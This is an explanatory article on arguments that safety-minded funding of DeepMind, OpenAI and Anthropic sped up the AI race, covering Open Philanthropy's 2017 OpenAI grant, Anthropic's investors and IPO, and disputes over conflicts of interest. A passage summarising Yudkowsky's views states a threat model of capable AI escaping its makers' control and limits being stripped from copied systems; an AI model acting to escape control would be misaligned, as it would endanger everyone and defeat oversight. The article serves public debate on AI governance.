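# Rationalist arguments that AI safety funding of labs sped up the AI race

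## Who funded the labs, and what the critics allege

Since 2010, people who feared that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe have put money into three of the companies that now lead its development: DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Many of them hoped that careful people would build the technology more safely than careless ones, or that funders could influence the companies building it. Critics, many from the same circles as the funders, argue that this money and endorsement helped start a race. They dispute whether founding OpenAI in 2015 was wise, whether one large philanthropic funder was independent, and whether Anthropic was honest with its first backers.

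### The people and organisations

Most of these critics are rationalists, members of the community that grew up around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing and the online forum LessWrong. Yudkowsky has argued for two decades that AI more capable than humans would probably escape human control. In 2000 he co-founded the organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which began working on that problem long before the large AI companies existed. The rationalist community overlaps with effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to do the most good with their money and careers. Effective altruists have funded much of the work on AI safety, the research and policy aimed at keeping AI systems from causing large-scale harm.

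Open Philanthropy is the funder at the centre of the dispute. The money it gives away comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, and became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Its staff recommend grants, and Good Ventures pays for most of them. Holden Karnofsky, who also co-founded GiveWell, ran Open Philanthropy during the years most relevant to the dispute.

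The organisation changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, after nearly all the disputed events. Coefficient Giving (2025) explained the change as part of an effort to advise more donors. It said it had directed over $100 million from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna in 2024, and more than twice that in 2025 before the announcement. By then the couple had given over $4 billion on its advice, for causes including malaria, farm animal welfare and AI safety.

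### DeepMind and OpenAI

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Safety was a concern from the beginning. Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist who wrote a history of the company, told Mounk in *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence* that Hassabis and Legg had met at a safety lecture.

DeepMind had no product or plan for one when it received its first large investment from Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's venture capital firm. Blockworks, drawing on Mallaby's book, reports that Founders Fund invested $2.3 million in December 2010 for nearly half the company, while Business Insider, citing the New York Times, gives about $2.25 million. Thiel also donated to Yudkowsky's institute, and Yudkowsky helped connect him with DeepMind (Hagey, 2025, *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*).

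Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype and later became one of the main donors to AI safety work, invested in DeepMind after Thiel. His investment fund joined the second and third funding rounds and ended up with about 1% of the shares. Elon Musk also invested. In 2014 he tried to buy the whole company but lost to Google. *Book review*, a LessWrong post on Mallaby's history, connects that episode with Musk's later dislike of Hassabis.

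Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported $600 million. UK company records that Pulse examined show that Thiel's Founders Fund held 4,490,487 of the 16,406,358 shares at the time, or about 27%. Hassabis held about 21%. At the reported price, Founders Fund would have received around $164 million.

OpenAI began partly as a response to DeepMind. In Mallaby's account, the early talks between Musk and Sam Altman, then head of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, were about being more responsible than DeepMind. They launched OpenAI as a nonprofit on 11 December 2015 and became its co-chairs. In its launch statement, OpenAI (2015) promised to work free of any need for financial return and to encourage its researchers to publish, and said AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". The donors were Altman, Musk, Thiel, OpenAI's technology chief Greg Brockman, the investors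 Reid Hoffman and Jessica Livingston, Amazon Web Services, the Indian software company Infosys, and Y Combinator's research arm. Together they committed $1 billion, though OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the first few years.

The sums that arrived were much smaller. Fortune (2024), citing OpenAI, reported that the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017. Altman later testified that OpenAI had "an extremely short runway of cash", and in 2018 it raised just under $50 million against a goal of $100 million, according to The Verge's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017*.

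Open Philanthropy began funding OpenAI in March 2017 with a grant of $30 million in general support, payable at $10 million a year for three years. By the totals above, that is a little over a fifth of what OpenAI raised as a nonprofit. OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed to support the whole organisation and to have Karnofsky join the board, where he and one other director would jointly oversee safety and governance work.

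Open Philanthropy (2017) said explicitly that it was funding OpenAI more to gain influence than to support research. It expected general support for OpenAI to do some good, but wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on" the partnership. It reasoned that if transformative AI came within 20 years, a lab at the leading edge would probably affect the outcome far more than any group that worked only on reducing risk. Only OpenAI and DeepMind seemed to be such labs. A funder that worked closely with one of them could press for more safety research inside it and make the subject more respectable outside it. Karnofsky planned to visit the office about once a week. Open Philanthropy also acknowledged that it had thought OpenAI's strong initial emphasis on distributing AI widely might be dangerous, though by 2017 it no longer knew of any clear difference of opinion. It disclosed personal relationships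 between Karnofsky and people at OpenAI.

Karnofsky stayed on the board until 2021 (Fortune, 2025). By then OpenAI had created a for-profit arm and taken $1 billion from Microsoft.

### Anthropic

At the start of 2021, a group of OpenAI employees who thought the company was not safe enough left to found Anthropic. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had been OpenAI's vice president of research, and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, had been OpenAI's vice president of safety and policy. At least nine more colleagues joined them, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021).

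Anthropic (2021) announced on 28 May that it had raised $124 million in its first funding round, led by Tallinn. Other investors included Moskovitz; Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google; the investor James McClave; and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a nonprofit since renamed Polaris Ventures. The company did not say how much each invested. Dario Amodei described the goal as research that would make AI systems "more capable, general, and reliable", followed by deployment that benefits people. He expected the company to concentrate on research in the near term.

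People who argue about this history often conflate Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic with Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. The grant was foundation money, and it came with a board seat but no shares or financial return. Moskovitz bought Anthropic shares with his own money, and they would gain value if the company did well. Anthropic named him among its investors, but not Open Philanthropy or Good Ventures. Forbes reported in November 2025 that neither Moskovitz and his wife nor their foundation owns any part of OpenAI.

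The two kinds of backing also gave different powers. Karnofsky was a voting director of OpenAI. Moskovitz was for a time a board observer at Anthropic, so he could attend meetings but not vote. However, Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI policy at Open Philanthropy, held a full seat on Anthropic's board until he gave it up in 2024.

In April 2022, about a year after its first round, Anthropic raised a much larger second round of $580 million. Anthropic said the round was led by Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and then one of the largest donors to effective altruist causes. Two of his senior colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, also took part, and Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research invested again. FTX supplied about $500 million of the total in exchange for non-voting shares, which carry a claim on the company's value but no say in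 its decisions. FTX went bankrupt that November, and Bankman-Fried later went to prison for fraud. In 2024 the bankruptcy estate sold Anthropic shares for $884 million, according to Fortune.

After FTX collapsed, Anthropic turned to larger commercial investors, mainly Amazon and Google. It released its chatbot Claude in 2023, and that September it published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which ties the development of stronger models to safety measures. The company has since revised the policy several times.

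In early 2025, before Anthropic went public, Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake in the company, then worth an estimated $500 million, into a nonprofit vehicle, giving up their personal claim on the profits. Tuna told Forbes that this would let them put any large return back into philanthropy and "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". Their spokesman, Mike Levine, later confirmed the timing to the New York Times and said the couple would not profit personally from a sale, but declined to name the nonprofit, so the public does not know who controls the shares or what rules govern the proceeds.

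Anthropic published its offering documents in October 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) explained in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that they set out five classes of common stock, one of which the public could buy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, elects most of the board. The seven co-founders together control 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Early backers have little formal power over the company now, regardless of what they believed they were supporting in 2021.

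Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 under the ticker ANT. The company sold shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, beating the $75 billion record SpaceX had set in June, according to Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*. The next day the underwriters bought additional shares, which brought the total to about $93.5 billion. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*, put the company's value that Friday at around $1.1 trillion, with Amazon and Google together holding about $316 billion of that and the co-founders about $142 billion.

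Moskovitz was unenthusiastic about the offering. "Cari and I invested in Anthropic to promote safety, not racing," he told the New York Times in a statement that Jacobine (2026) reproduced on LessWrong in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. He added that AI was moving too fast and that Anthropic and every other frontier company should slow down. By then the stake he and Tuna had transferred was worth billions.

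Money may soon flow back from Anthropic to the funders of AI safety. Each co-founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares. The pledges are not legally binding, but at that Friday's price they would come to well over $100 billion. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* described Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic executives and one of the two organisations likely to handle most of the new philanthropy from AI fortunes.

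### What the critics allege

Critics say that all this support "sped up the race", a phrase they use for two different effects that a single act can have at once. Sometimes they mean that powerful AI arrives sooner. If a donation lets a lab train a model in 2019 that nobody would otherwise have trained before 2021, it has brought powerful AI two years nearer, even if the lab has no competitors. At other times they mean that more companies compete, or that each is under more pressure. If a lab's former employees start a rival, and the older lab cuts its safety testing from six months to six weeks to stay ahead, competition has become more dangerous, even if the technology arrives no earlier.

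Both claims are about counterfactual impact, the difference an act made compared with what would have happened without it. A lab that spent a safety donor's $30 million may have grown faster because of it, or may have found the same sum elsewhere within months. Much of the argument about Anthropic also depends on the concept of the capabilities frontier, the level of the most capable AI models at a given time. A company pushes the frontier when it builds or releases a model more capable than any existing one. A company that stays just behind the frontier can still compete for customers and staff, which could add to the pressure on its rivals.

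The critics make three independent charges. Yudkowsky and those who agree with him allege that founding and funding these labs did harm by hastening dangerous AI or by leading more companies to compete to build it. Oliver Habryka, who leads the organisation that runs LessWrong, and others allege that ties to Anthropic compromised Open Philanthropy's judgement. Other critics allege that Anthropic's leaders won over early backers with false assurances that the company would not push the capabilities frontier.

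## Whether founding and funding the labs sped up the race

Yudkowsky has made the harshest version of the charge that founding the labs sped up the race. In 2021 he wrote on Twitter that OpenAI's launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival", and that nobody involved had done anything else of comparable importance in their lives. He blamed Musk above all, writing that Musk had destroyed the "nascent spirit of cooperation" that existed before the launch by making the argument about who would get the technology.

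Yudkowsky told the story at more length in 2023 on Bankless, a podcast about cryptocurrency. Musk had attended a conference on the risk of an AI disaster, and Yudkowsky had hoped that powerful people were at last taking notice. The conference led to OpenAI, which he called "fairly nearly the worst possible way of doing anything".

Yudkowsky objected to OpenAI's openness. Its founders feared that a small elite would control AI, so they promised to spread it widely. Musk had once compared building AI to "summoning the demon", and Yudkowsky described Musk's remedy as putting a summoning circle in every household. Yudkowsky thought control by an elite was the wrong concern, because nobody knows how to make a very capable AI do what its makers want, and such a system would kill everyone regardless of who owned it. He expects any workable safety method to depend on strict limits, such as a cap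 on how much computation the system may use on a problem. Anyone who obtains a copy can remove those limits, so a careful lab that publishes its work also gives careless labs the means to build a dangerous system.

The claim about lost cooperation is the hardest part of this case to check. When LessWrong members discussed the tweets in 2021, one asked what cooperation OpenAI was supposed to have wrecked, and another doubted that the labs would have cooperated much in the following six years if OpenAI had not been founded. In Mallaby's history, Musk and Altman's early talks were about being more responsible than DeepMind, which suggests that there was little trust before OpenAI existed. Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, similarly recalls that when MIRI staff privately voiced doubts about OpenAI, people told them it was crucial to support Musk and Altman because Hassabis was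 untrustworthy.

### How a second lab could speed things up

The other arguments apply whatever people's intentions were in 2015. A commenter in the 2021 discussion argued that OpenAI had made matters worse in three ways. First, DeepMind had been the clear leader, and two leading labs are harder to coordinate than one. Second, OpenAI encouraged researchers to expect that everyone would publish their methods and release their models, so a lab that wanted to keep a dangerous result secret would have to resist its own staff as well as outsiders. Third, OpenAI published the results that persuaded others to build large language models.

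Those results were unusually useful to a competitor. In 2020 OpenAI researchers showed that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as its builders add computing power, by roughly a tenth for every tenfold increase. The same year they described GPT-3, a very large model that could do many tasks nobody had specifically trained it for. A rival no longer had to gamble on an unproven idea and could estimate what a given budget would buy. Publishing these results is the best candidate for an act that sped up the race in both senses, because it attracted money sooner and to more companies. The commenter conceded that other labs and the same discoveries would probably have come without OpenAI, but claimed that OpenAI made them come faster.

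In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017), the rationalist blogger Ben Hoffman argued that OpenAI did harm whether or not its research led towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. If it did, OpenAI's existence would push DeepMind to hurry. A lab with a comfortable lead can stop to check its work, but one with a close rival may skip some safety steps because it fears what the rival will release. The rival, which trusts itself more, will see this and rush too. If the research did not lead towards superintelligence, which Hoffman thought more likely, OpenAI would still draw money, talent and attention away from groups working on the long-term problem. The later success of large language models makes his argument about rivalry look like the more important of the two.

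Readers of the post objected that it wrongly described a race between only two competitors. Google Brain, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu were all doing serious AI research before OpenAI opened. Later events support these readers on one important point, since in 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design on which the GPT models are based. Other labs were also publishing freely, so OpenAI did not start this practice, though it may have strengthened it.

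Andrew Schreiber, one of the commenters, thought OpenAI's contribution to the race was tiny compared with that of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. AlphaGo beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016 and then won 60 games in a row against other leading players, and Schreiber expected governments in East Asia to respond with large investments. This is a good defence of OpenAI but not of safety-minded funders in general, since Tallinn had invested in DeepMind and Yudkowsky had helped it reach Thiel.

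Some defenders go further and argue that an early start made the race safer. If nobody had tried to build a large language model until 2025, they say, chips would have been much cheaper, and the first company to try could have gone from a weak system to a very strong one in a few months, leaving society little time to react. On this view, a smaller lab gave society some warning by demonstrating the approach in 2020. A LessWrong commenter replied that chips did not improve on a fixed schedule. After OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in 2022, companies rushing to compete poured money into Nvidia and its suppliers, so a later start would also have slowed hardware progress. The commenter admitted to having no sound way to model this, and nobody else in these debates has produced one.

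### What the 2017 grant could have changed

Open Philanthropy's grant is easier to quantify. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, so its total expenses must have been around $32 million. The grant paid $10 million a year, nearly a third of that total.

The whole $30 million was 3% of the sum pledged at OpenAI's launch, but over a fifth of what donors actually gave. The grant began in the year Musk suspended his donations, and money can matter more than its share of the budget suggests when a lab is running short. Bensinger, who calls Open Philanthropy's bet on OpenAI a disaster, thinks the shortage made it possible to buy a board seat.

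These percentages don't measure acceleration, but they allow a rough estimate. If no other donor had replaced the $30 million grant, and OpenAI's research had slowed in proportion to its budget, the lab would have ended up about a year behind, since the grant was a little less than it spent in 2017. The true figure is probably lower, because other donors might have filled part of the gap, and OpenAI's budget grew so quickly that $30 million soon bought far less than a year's work. Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019 was 33 times the size of the grant. But the figure could be higher if a shortage of cash in 2017 or 2018 would have closed the lab or driven away the few researchers behind GPT. A year's delay at OpenAI also would not have delayed every other lab by a year. DeepMind spent about $442 million in 2017, roughly 14 times as much as OpenAI.

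Karnofsky's organisation had defended the grant as a way to gain influence over a leading lab. Hoffman noted at the time that the organisation did not think OpenAI was short of money. If that was right, the $30 million did very little to speed up the race, and the grant should be judged by what Karnofsky achieved on the board. One commenter on Hoffman's post claimed that safety-minded employees, and now Karnofsky, had already made OpenAI open in name only. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, for about nine months because it feared misuse. That fits the claim, but there is no public evidence that Karnofsky's board seat was the reason.

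Many critics worry more about the people who followed the money than about the money itself. In 2021 a writer on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, complained that 80,000 Hours, an EA careers organisation, was still advertising jobs at OpenAI that had nothing to do with safety. A few people can matter a great deal in this field. A LessWrong commenter gave the example of Alec Radford, the OpenAI researcher behind the first GPT model, and doubted that anyone else would have had the idea a month later if Radford had retired.

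Safety researchers also did work that improved the labs' products. The essay *What just happened?* traces how OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic each turned "alignment research", the study of making an AI's goals match its makers' intentions, towards making their models more capable. A participant in a later debate pointed to WebGPT, a system that answered questions by searching the web. Many alignment researchers worked on it, and it was a forerunner of ChatGPT, which was perhaps the biggest boost the AI industry has ever had.

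In the 2021 discussion, a defender of OpenAI pointed out that it had employed respected safety researchers from early on. The commenter who had listed OpenAI's harms answered that those researchers could probably have found jobs at DeepMind, so their work was no argument for founding OpenAI. The same reasoning weakens the complaint about WebGPT, because if the researchers would have done similar work at DeepMind, their choice of employer affected which lab was ahead more than how fast the whole field moved.

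### Anthropic and its investors

Remmelt Ellen, who helps run the training programme AI Safety Camp, applies the argument about people to Anthropic. Ellen criticises eight people who worked together at OpenAI and went on to found or lead Anthropic. Most of them had worked directly on scaling up or releasing GPT-2 and GPT-3. Ellen argues that they did the worst damage at OpenAI, that their later conduct at Anthropic was less bad but added to the damage, and that they have made no safety breakthrough large enough to justify the speed-up.

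If Ellen is right about the order of events, Anthropic's first investors are not responsible for most of the harm, because it happened before they invested, but they are responsible for adding a competitor. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in 2023 that rumours of a chatbot from Anthropic had spread inside OpenAI in late 2022, and that OpenAI's leaders then told staff to launch their own within weeks, which led to ChatGPT. Anthropic had not yet released anything to the public, so a safety-minded lab could add to the pressure on its rivals merely by being close behind them.

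Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round, has responded to this kind of criticism by saying that venture capitalists would have invested if he had not. That is clearly true of later years, when Amazon and Google invested billions. It is less certain for 2021 and 2022, when FTX supplied most of the money Anthropic raised. Ordinary investors might have provided the money instead, though perhaps later or in smaller amounts.

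Tallinn has also conceded that the calculation changes if he thinks of himself as one of many similar investors. Suppose ten people who worry about AI each reason that the other nine will fund a company anyway. Each is right that refusing alone would change nothing, so all ten invest and together they fund the company. Wei Dai, a cryptographer and long-standing LessWrong writer, declined to invest in Anthropic. His refusal achieved nothing by Tallinn's original reasoning, but was the right policy for the whole group by the reasoning in Tallinn's concession.

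A different defence accepts that Anthropic sped up AI but argues that it sped up safety more. A commenter in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, put the world's annual spending at $0.1 billion on AI safety and $200 billion on capabilities. On those figures, a company that added $1 billion to each would multiply safety spending by eleven and raise capabilities spending by 0.5%. Another commenter answered that 22 years of alignment work had produced very little, and that most of what researchers learn also helps build stronger systems. The first commenter's arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't measure what the spending achieves, which is what the two disagree about.

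### Who started it, and whether time helps

The most direct challenge to the argument that someone else would have done it came in April 2026, in an exchange that began on X and continued on LessWrong. Bensinger opened it with a post criticising how effective altruists had handled AI. He said he was usually a little sceptical when people blamed someone for worsening the race, since someone else might have done the same. He thought this excuse was weaker for effective altruists because their mix of traits and views was unusual. In his view, an ordinary scientist in their position would have been more likely to say plainly that the technology was frightening, and an ordinary politician or voter would have been more likely to want it banned.

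Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and had himself criticised OpenAI's openness at its founding, replied that MIRI had no standing to complain, because it had introduced DeepMind to its funders, drawn Altman and Musk into AI, and filled Silicon Valley with excitement about superintelligence. Altman had similarly written in 2023 that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can). People other than MIRI's opponents have raised the idea too. Alexander Berger, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, said in a 2021 interview that the physicist Michael Nielsen thought effective altruists' fears about AI had helped bring about DeepMind and OpenAI, and that this was one of those fears' biggest effects. Berger did not say Nielsen was right, but had seen few effective altruists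 grapple with the possibility.

Bensinger called the story a myth that spreads because it is funny and because it suits Altman. He does not believe MIRI brought powerful AI nearer on balance, and thinks any such effect was small. He wrote that in his 13 years there, the fear of bringing it nearer had constrained everything he published. Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research and criticised both sides, also thought Alexander's accusation quite unfair. Another participant pointed out that much of the early excitement came from elsewhere, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's bestselling book *Superintelligence*.

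The accusation is strongest for DeepMind, because Yudkowsky did help connect it with Thiel. For OpenAI, it rests largely on the word of Altman, who has a stake in the story. Even if the accusation is true, it does not excuse the funders. If a warning and an introduction were enough to speed up the race, then $30 million and a public endorsement almost certainly sped it up too.

Alexander's second argument was that a slower race would have been worth little. If the critics had had their way, he wrote, Anthropic would not exist, no safety-minded people would have joined the labs, and the leaders would be OpenAI, Meta and Musk's company xAI, none of them with a serious alignment team. In return the world would have gained a couple of years, which Alexander considered pointless. He cares about how long people have between recognizing the danger and facing it, and he expects them to recognize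 it only as the technology advances, so delaying the technology would delay that recognition too. *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023) had defended OpenAI on related grounds, arguing that it had reduced the overall risk because its useful but fallible products gave the public something concrete to discuss.

Alexander compares the real world with one that still has OpenAI but lacks Anthropic and the safety staff. Yudkowsky objects to the founding of OpenAI, without which there might have been no ChatGPT, no Anthropic and perhaps no xAI. Someone could think both that OpenAI should never have existed and that, once it did, Anthropic improved matters.

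Habryka rejected the idea that extra years are wasted unless the public is already alarmed. He agreed that the political will to halt AI development would come only later, but thought that preparations for a halt take a long time and should have begun years ago. More than 200 people who feared AI had gone to work at Anthropic or tried to steer OpenAI from within. He argued that they could instead have drafted treaties, encouraged talks between the United States and China, prepared material for Congress, and explained the danger in books and films. Governments would then have had the means to stop for many years once they wanted to. This is the best answer to Alexander, because it identifies useful work that can be done even while the public is calm. However, a good machine learning engineer may be no use at drafting a treaty, and some of these people went to Anthropic because they did not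 believe a treaty would work.

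## Whether Open Philanthropy was too close to Anthropic

Open Philanthropy's personal ties to Anthropic's founders are older than Anthropic. On the page announcing its 2017 grant to OpenAI, Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised it on technical questions and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, whom he later married. She helped found Anthropic in 2021, when he was still one of Open Philanthropy's leaders. He took a job at Anthropic in early 2025.

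Muehlhauser's seat on Anthropic's board and Moskovitz's shares in the company added to these ties. In late 2025, Joe Carlsmith announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was moving too. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy and led the team that examined the beliefs behind its AI grants. At Anthropic, he would help design the character of its Claude models.

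Nobody disputes these facts, but people disagree about whether they changed anything. Anthropic has not named Open Philanthropy as an investor, so any favouritism would have to show in how the funder treated others, for example if it refused to fund groups that wanted Anthropic to stop.

### Which groups lost their funding

Habryka set out his criticism in a long LessWrong comment that was circulating by early November 2024. He wrote that he could think of hardly any organisation he had ever been excited about that Open Philanthropy still wanted to fund. His examples included MIRI, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the Center for Applied Rationality, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to individuals and small projects. He also listed his own organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, so he had a direct interest in the matter.

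He qualified the list within hours. Open Philanthropy had recently funded FAR AI and AI Impacts, which he thought were good. The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, had mostly been avoiding Open Philanthropy's money to limit conflicts of interest, so its absence from the grant lists didn't mean the funder disapproved of it.

In Habryka's account, Open Philanthropy had come to avoid anyone who might embarrass it. Grantees had to show what it considered good judgement in public, and could not say strange things or strain Moskovitz's relationships. He wrote that staff would never state such a rule, and that people who failed to infer it would get less money each year. He repeated the charge on a podcast in May 2025. *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* (TelleenLawton, 2025) summarises his claims that Moskovitz became more worried about his own reputation around mid-2023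 or early 2024, and that projects then had to be obviously safe for that reputation because staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. Open Philanthropy declined to record its own episode and sent a written response.

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of areas that made up less than 5% of its annual giving. Tremlett (2024) pointed out in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* that neither Good Ventures nor Open Philanthropy had published a list of the areas or organisations affected. Habryka called the announcement misleading. He said that a group with the wrong associations lost support for all its work, including work in areas that Good Ventures still funded. His evidence came from private conversations, which outsiders cannot check.

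His claim about politics is easier to test. He wrote that Open Philanthropy would not fund policy work "even slightly right of center", and said the reason was Moskovitz's involvement with the Democratic Party, not conflicts of interest. Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, replied, "This is false." The only counterexample anyone offered was a think tank in Norway. Habryka then gave an AI model a spreadsheet of 151 grants from 2024. The model found no right-of-centre American policy groups and classed 11 grants as left-of-centre. But those 11 included money for housing reform and promoting plant-based food, so the exercise mostly suggests that few of the grants were partisan.

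Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog (2024) in *lukeprog's Quick takes*, came closest to settling the question. He confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for "some kinds" of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. But he said the limits were fuzzy and much narrower than Habryka claimed, and that his team regularly recommended conservative projects to other donors. Both Habryka's claim and Robinson's denial were therefore too strong.

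Muehlhauser also warned that most guesses about why Open Philanthropy had refused a grant were wrong. It turns down most of what it sees, often because another project has priority or another donor is a better fit. Peter Favaloro, who makes its technical AI safety grants, gave a more mundane reason for why there were so few of them. He said Open Philanthropy had struggled to hire grantmakers, and when it looked for projects it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent ones ready for funding. This could explain why Open Philanthropy was slow to fund new groups, but not why it stopped funding Lightcone, which it already knew well.

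The timing also counts against Anthropic as the main cause of Open Philanthropy's turn away from the rationalists. Habryka said that Open Philanthropy had funded nearly everyone on his list, directly or indirectly, in 2022. Anthropic was a year old by then, and Karnofsky had been married to one of its founders since it began. One reader of the comment suspected that Open Philanthropy changed because Karnofsky stepped back, since less politically skilled leaders would be more cautious. If that is right, the turn came just as the person with the closest tie to Anthropic was leaving.

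In April 2026, Habryka argued that Moskovitz's change of heart was connected to Anthropic's growing position among effective altruists. He wrote that he had predicted something like it by watching that position grow, without knowing Moskovitz's views, but he did not point to a written record of the prediction. He thinks both developments follow from a habit of seeking influence first and expecting good results to come later. He also rejects the idea that Open Philanthropy would have done well with a different donor, and thinks its overall effect has been bad even allowing for the limits Good Ventures set.

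### The price of criticising Anthropic

Habryka's 2024 comment was milder about Anthropic than his reputation as a critic suggests. He thought it "slightly risky" for a grantee to say that the company was harmful or should stop, but fine to mix praise with criticism. He wrote that Open Philanthropy had once been much worse about this but had become more reasonable, and that its caution did more damage elsewhere. He thought grantees could by then safely criticise OpenAI, because Open Philanthropy had no relationship with the company left to protect after the failed attempt to remove Altman in 2023.

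The writer he was answering, probably Michael Dickens, put far more weight on Anthropic. Until about a year earlier, the writer had considered Open Philanthropy the best source of analysis in effective altruism, and still thought it was probably sound on causes other than AI. On AI, it seemed to the writer reluctant to fund anyone who was trying to stop the companies. The writer mentioned Moskovitz's investment but borrowed the economist Bryan Caplan's point that friendship is often a bigger conflict of interest than money. If so, moving Moskovitz's shares into a nonprofit did not remove the problem. An Anthropic employee similarly wrote on LessWrong that owning shares hardly affected their decisions and that the distortion from friends and colleagues was "vastly larger".

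Muehlhauser answered that he thinks frontier AI companies are creating enormous risks, that their precautions are inadequate, and that people should criticise reckless behaviour more often. In January 2025 he posted about thirty examples of staff and grantees doing so. Habryka queried some of the names, and Muehlhauser removed two Vox journalists whose section Open Philanthropy had never funded. The list shows that grantees could take the money and still criticise AI companies. It doesn't show whether they could criticise Anthropic harshly, since Habryka had already said that criticism of OpenAI and measured criticism of Anthropic were safe. A better test would be whether a group could call for Anthropic to close and keep its grant.

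Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board until 2024, so he is well informed but not detached. He acknowledged that some organisations might prefer donors without Open Philanthropy's connections to AI companies. How easily they could find such donors is disputed. Habryka estimated that Good Ventures supplied about 95% of the money that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser said this was untrue, particularly for his own AI policy team, and Habryka conceded that the share there might be much lower.

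### How much of the field works at Anthropic

Anthropic might also influence the field through the people it employs. In April 2026 Habryka claimed that more than half of the AI safety talent in effective altruism works there, with a best guess of about 55%. He thinks employment is close to the strongest ordinary reason to defer to someone. He therefore thinks it is misleading to treat effective altruists and Anthropic as two separate groups, even if many individuals disagree with the company.

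He said he had reached the figure by building spreadsheets over several years and checking the number with other people. When he listed organisations with full-time safety staff, Anthropic's share came out well above half, which he thought was an overcount. The 55% is "talent-weighted", so researchers he considers stronger count for more. For example, if Anthropic employed 40 out of 100 safety researchers and he judged each of them to be worth 1.8 of the others, its share would be about 55% rather than 40%. He did not publish the spreadsheets or the weights in the exchange.

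One participant doubted the figure, especially if it was meant to include people in non-technical roles, and doubted that it proved much. The participant noted that rationalists and Open Philanthropy's staff also date each other and move between the two groups, yet still disagree about a great deal. That is a fair objection to treating the groups as one, but it does not show that employees are as free to criticise as outsiders.

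Carlsmith is one of the people such a count would include, and he addressed most of the objections when he announced that he was joining Anthropic. He thinks the technology it is building has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He wrote that in a wiser world, nobody would allow Anthropic to try to build superintelligence. He joined anyway because he thinks the company does more good than harm, mainly through things that only a leading lab can do, such as setting an example in testing for danger and supporting regulation. He feels worse about the present situation when he imagines it without Anthropic, though he admitted to being less sure of this than he would like.

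Carlsmith accepted that Anthropic already employs a large share of the people who work on safety, and that this could discourage criticism and expose the field to one company's mistakes. He joined anyway because he thought his particular work would be most useful there. Before joining, he negotiated terms to protect his independence. Anthropic must approve what he publishes about his work for it, but he may write freely on other subjects in his own name. He also planned to manage his finances so that he could afford to leave. Still, he wrote that he would not feel obliged to speak up whenever he disagreed with the company. His case shows that a person can join Anthropic without adopting its views. It also supports part of Habryka's worry, since a prominent independent writer on AI risk now needs the company's permission to publish on one important subject.

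### What Open Philanthropy believed about AI

Yudkowsky (2025) makes a different complaint, about Open Philanthropy's judgement before Anthropic mattered much. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, published in December 2025, he set out what he had been saying in private and asked people to correct it. He believed that Open Philanthropy and effective altruists in Oxford had expected powerful AI too late and worried about it too little, and that these beliefs had decided who got money. As evidence he cited a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, an Open Philanthropy researcher, whose median estimate put powerful AI about 30 years away, and a later report by Carlsmith that put the risk of catastrophe at about 5%. He asked for proof that anyone with shorter timelines or greater fears had controlled substantial funding before ChatGPT.

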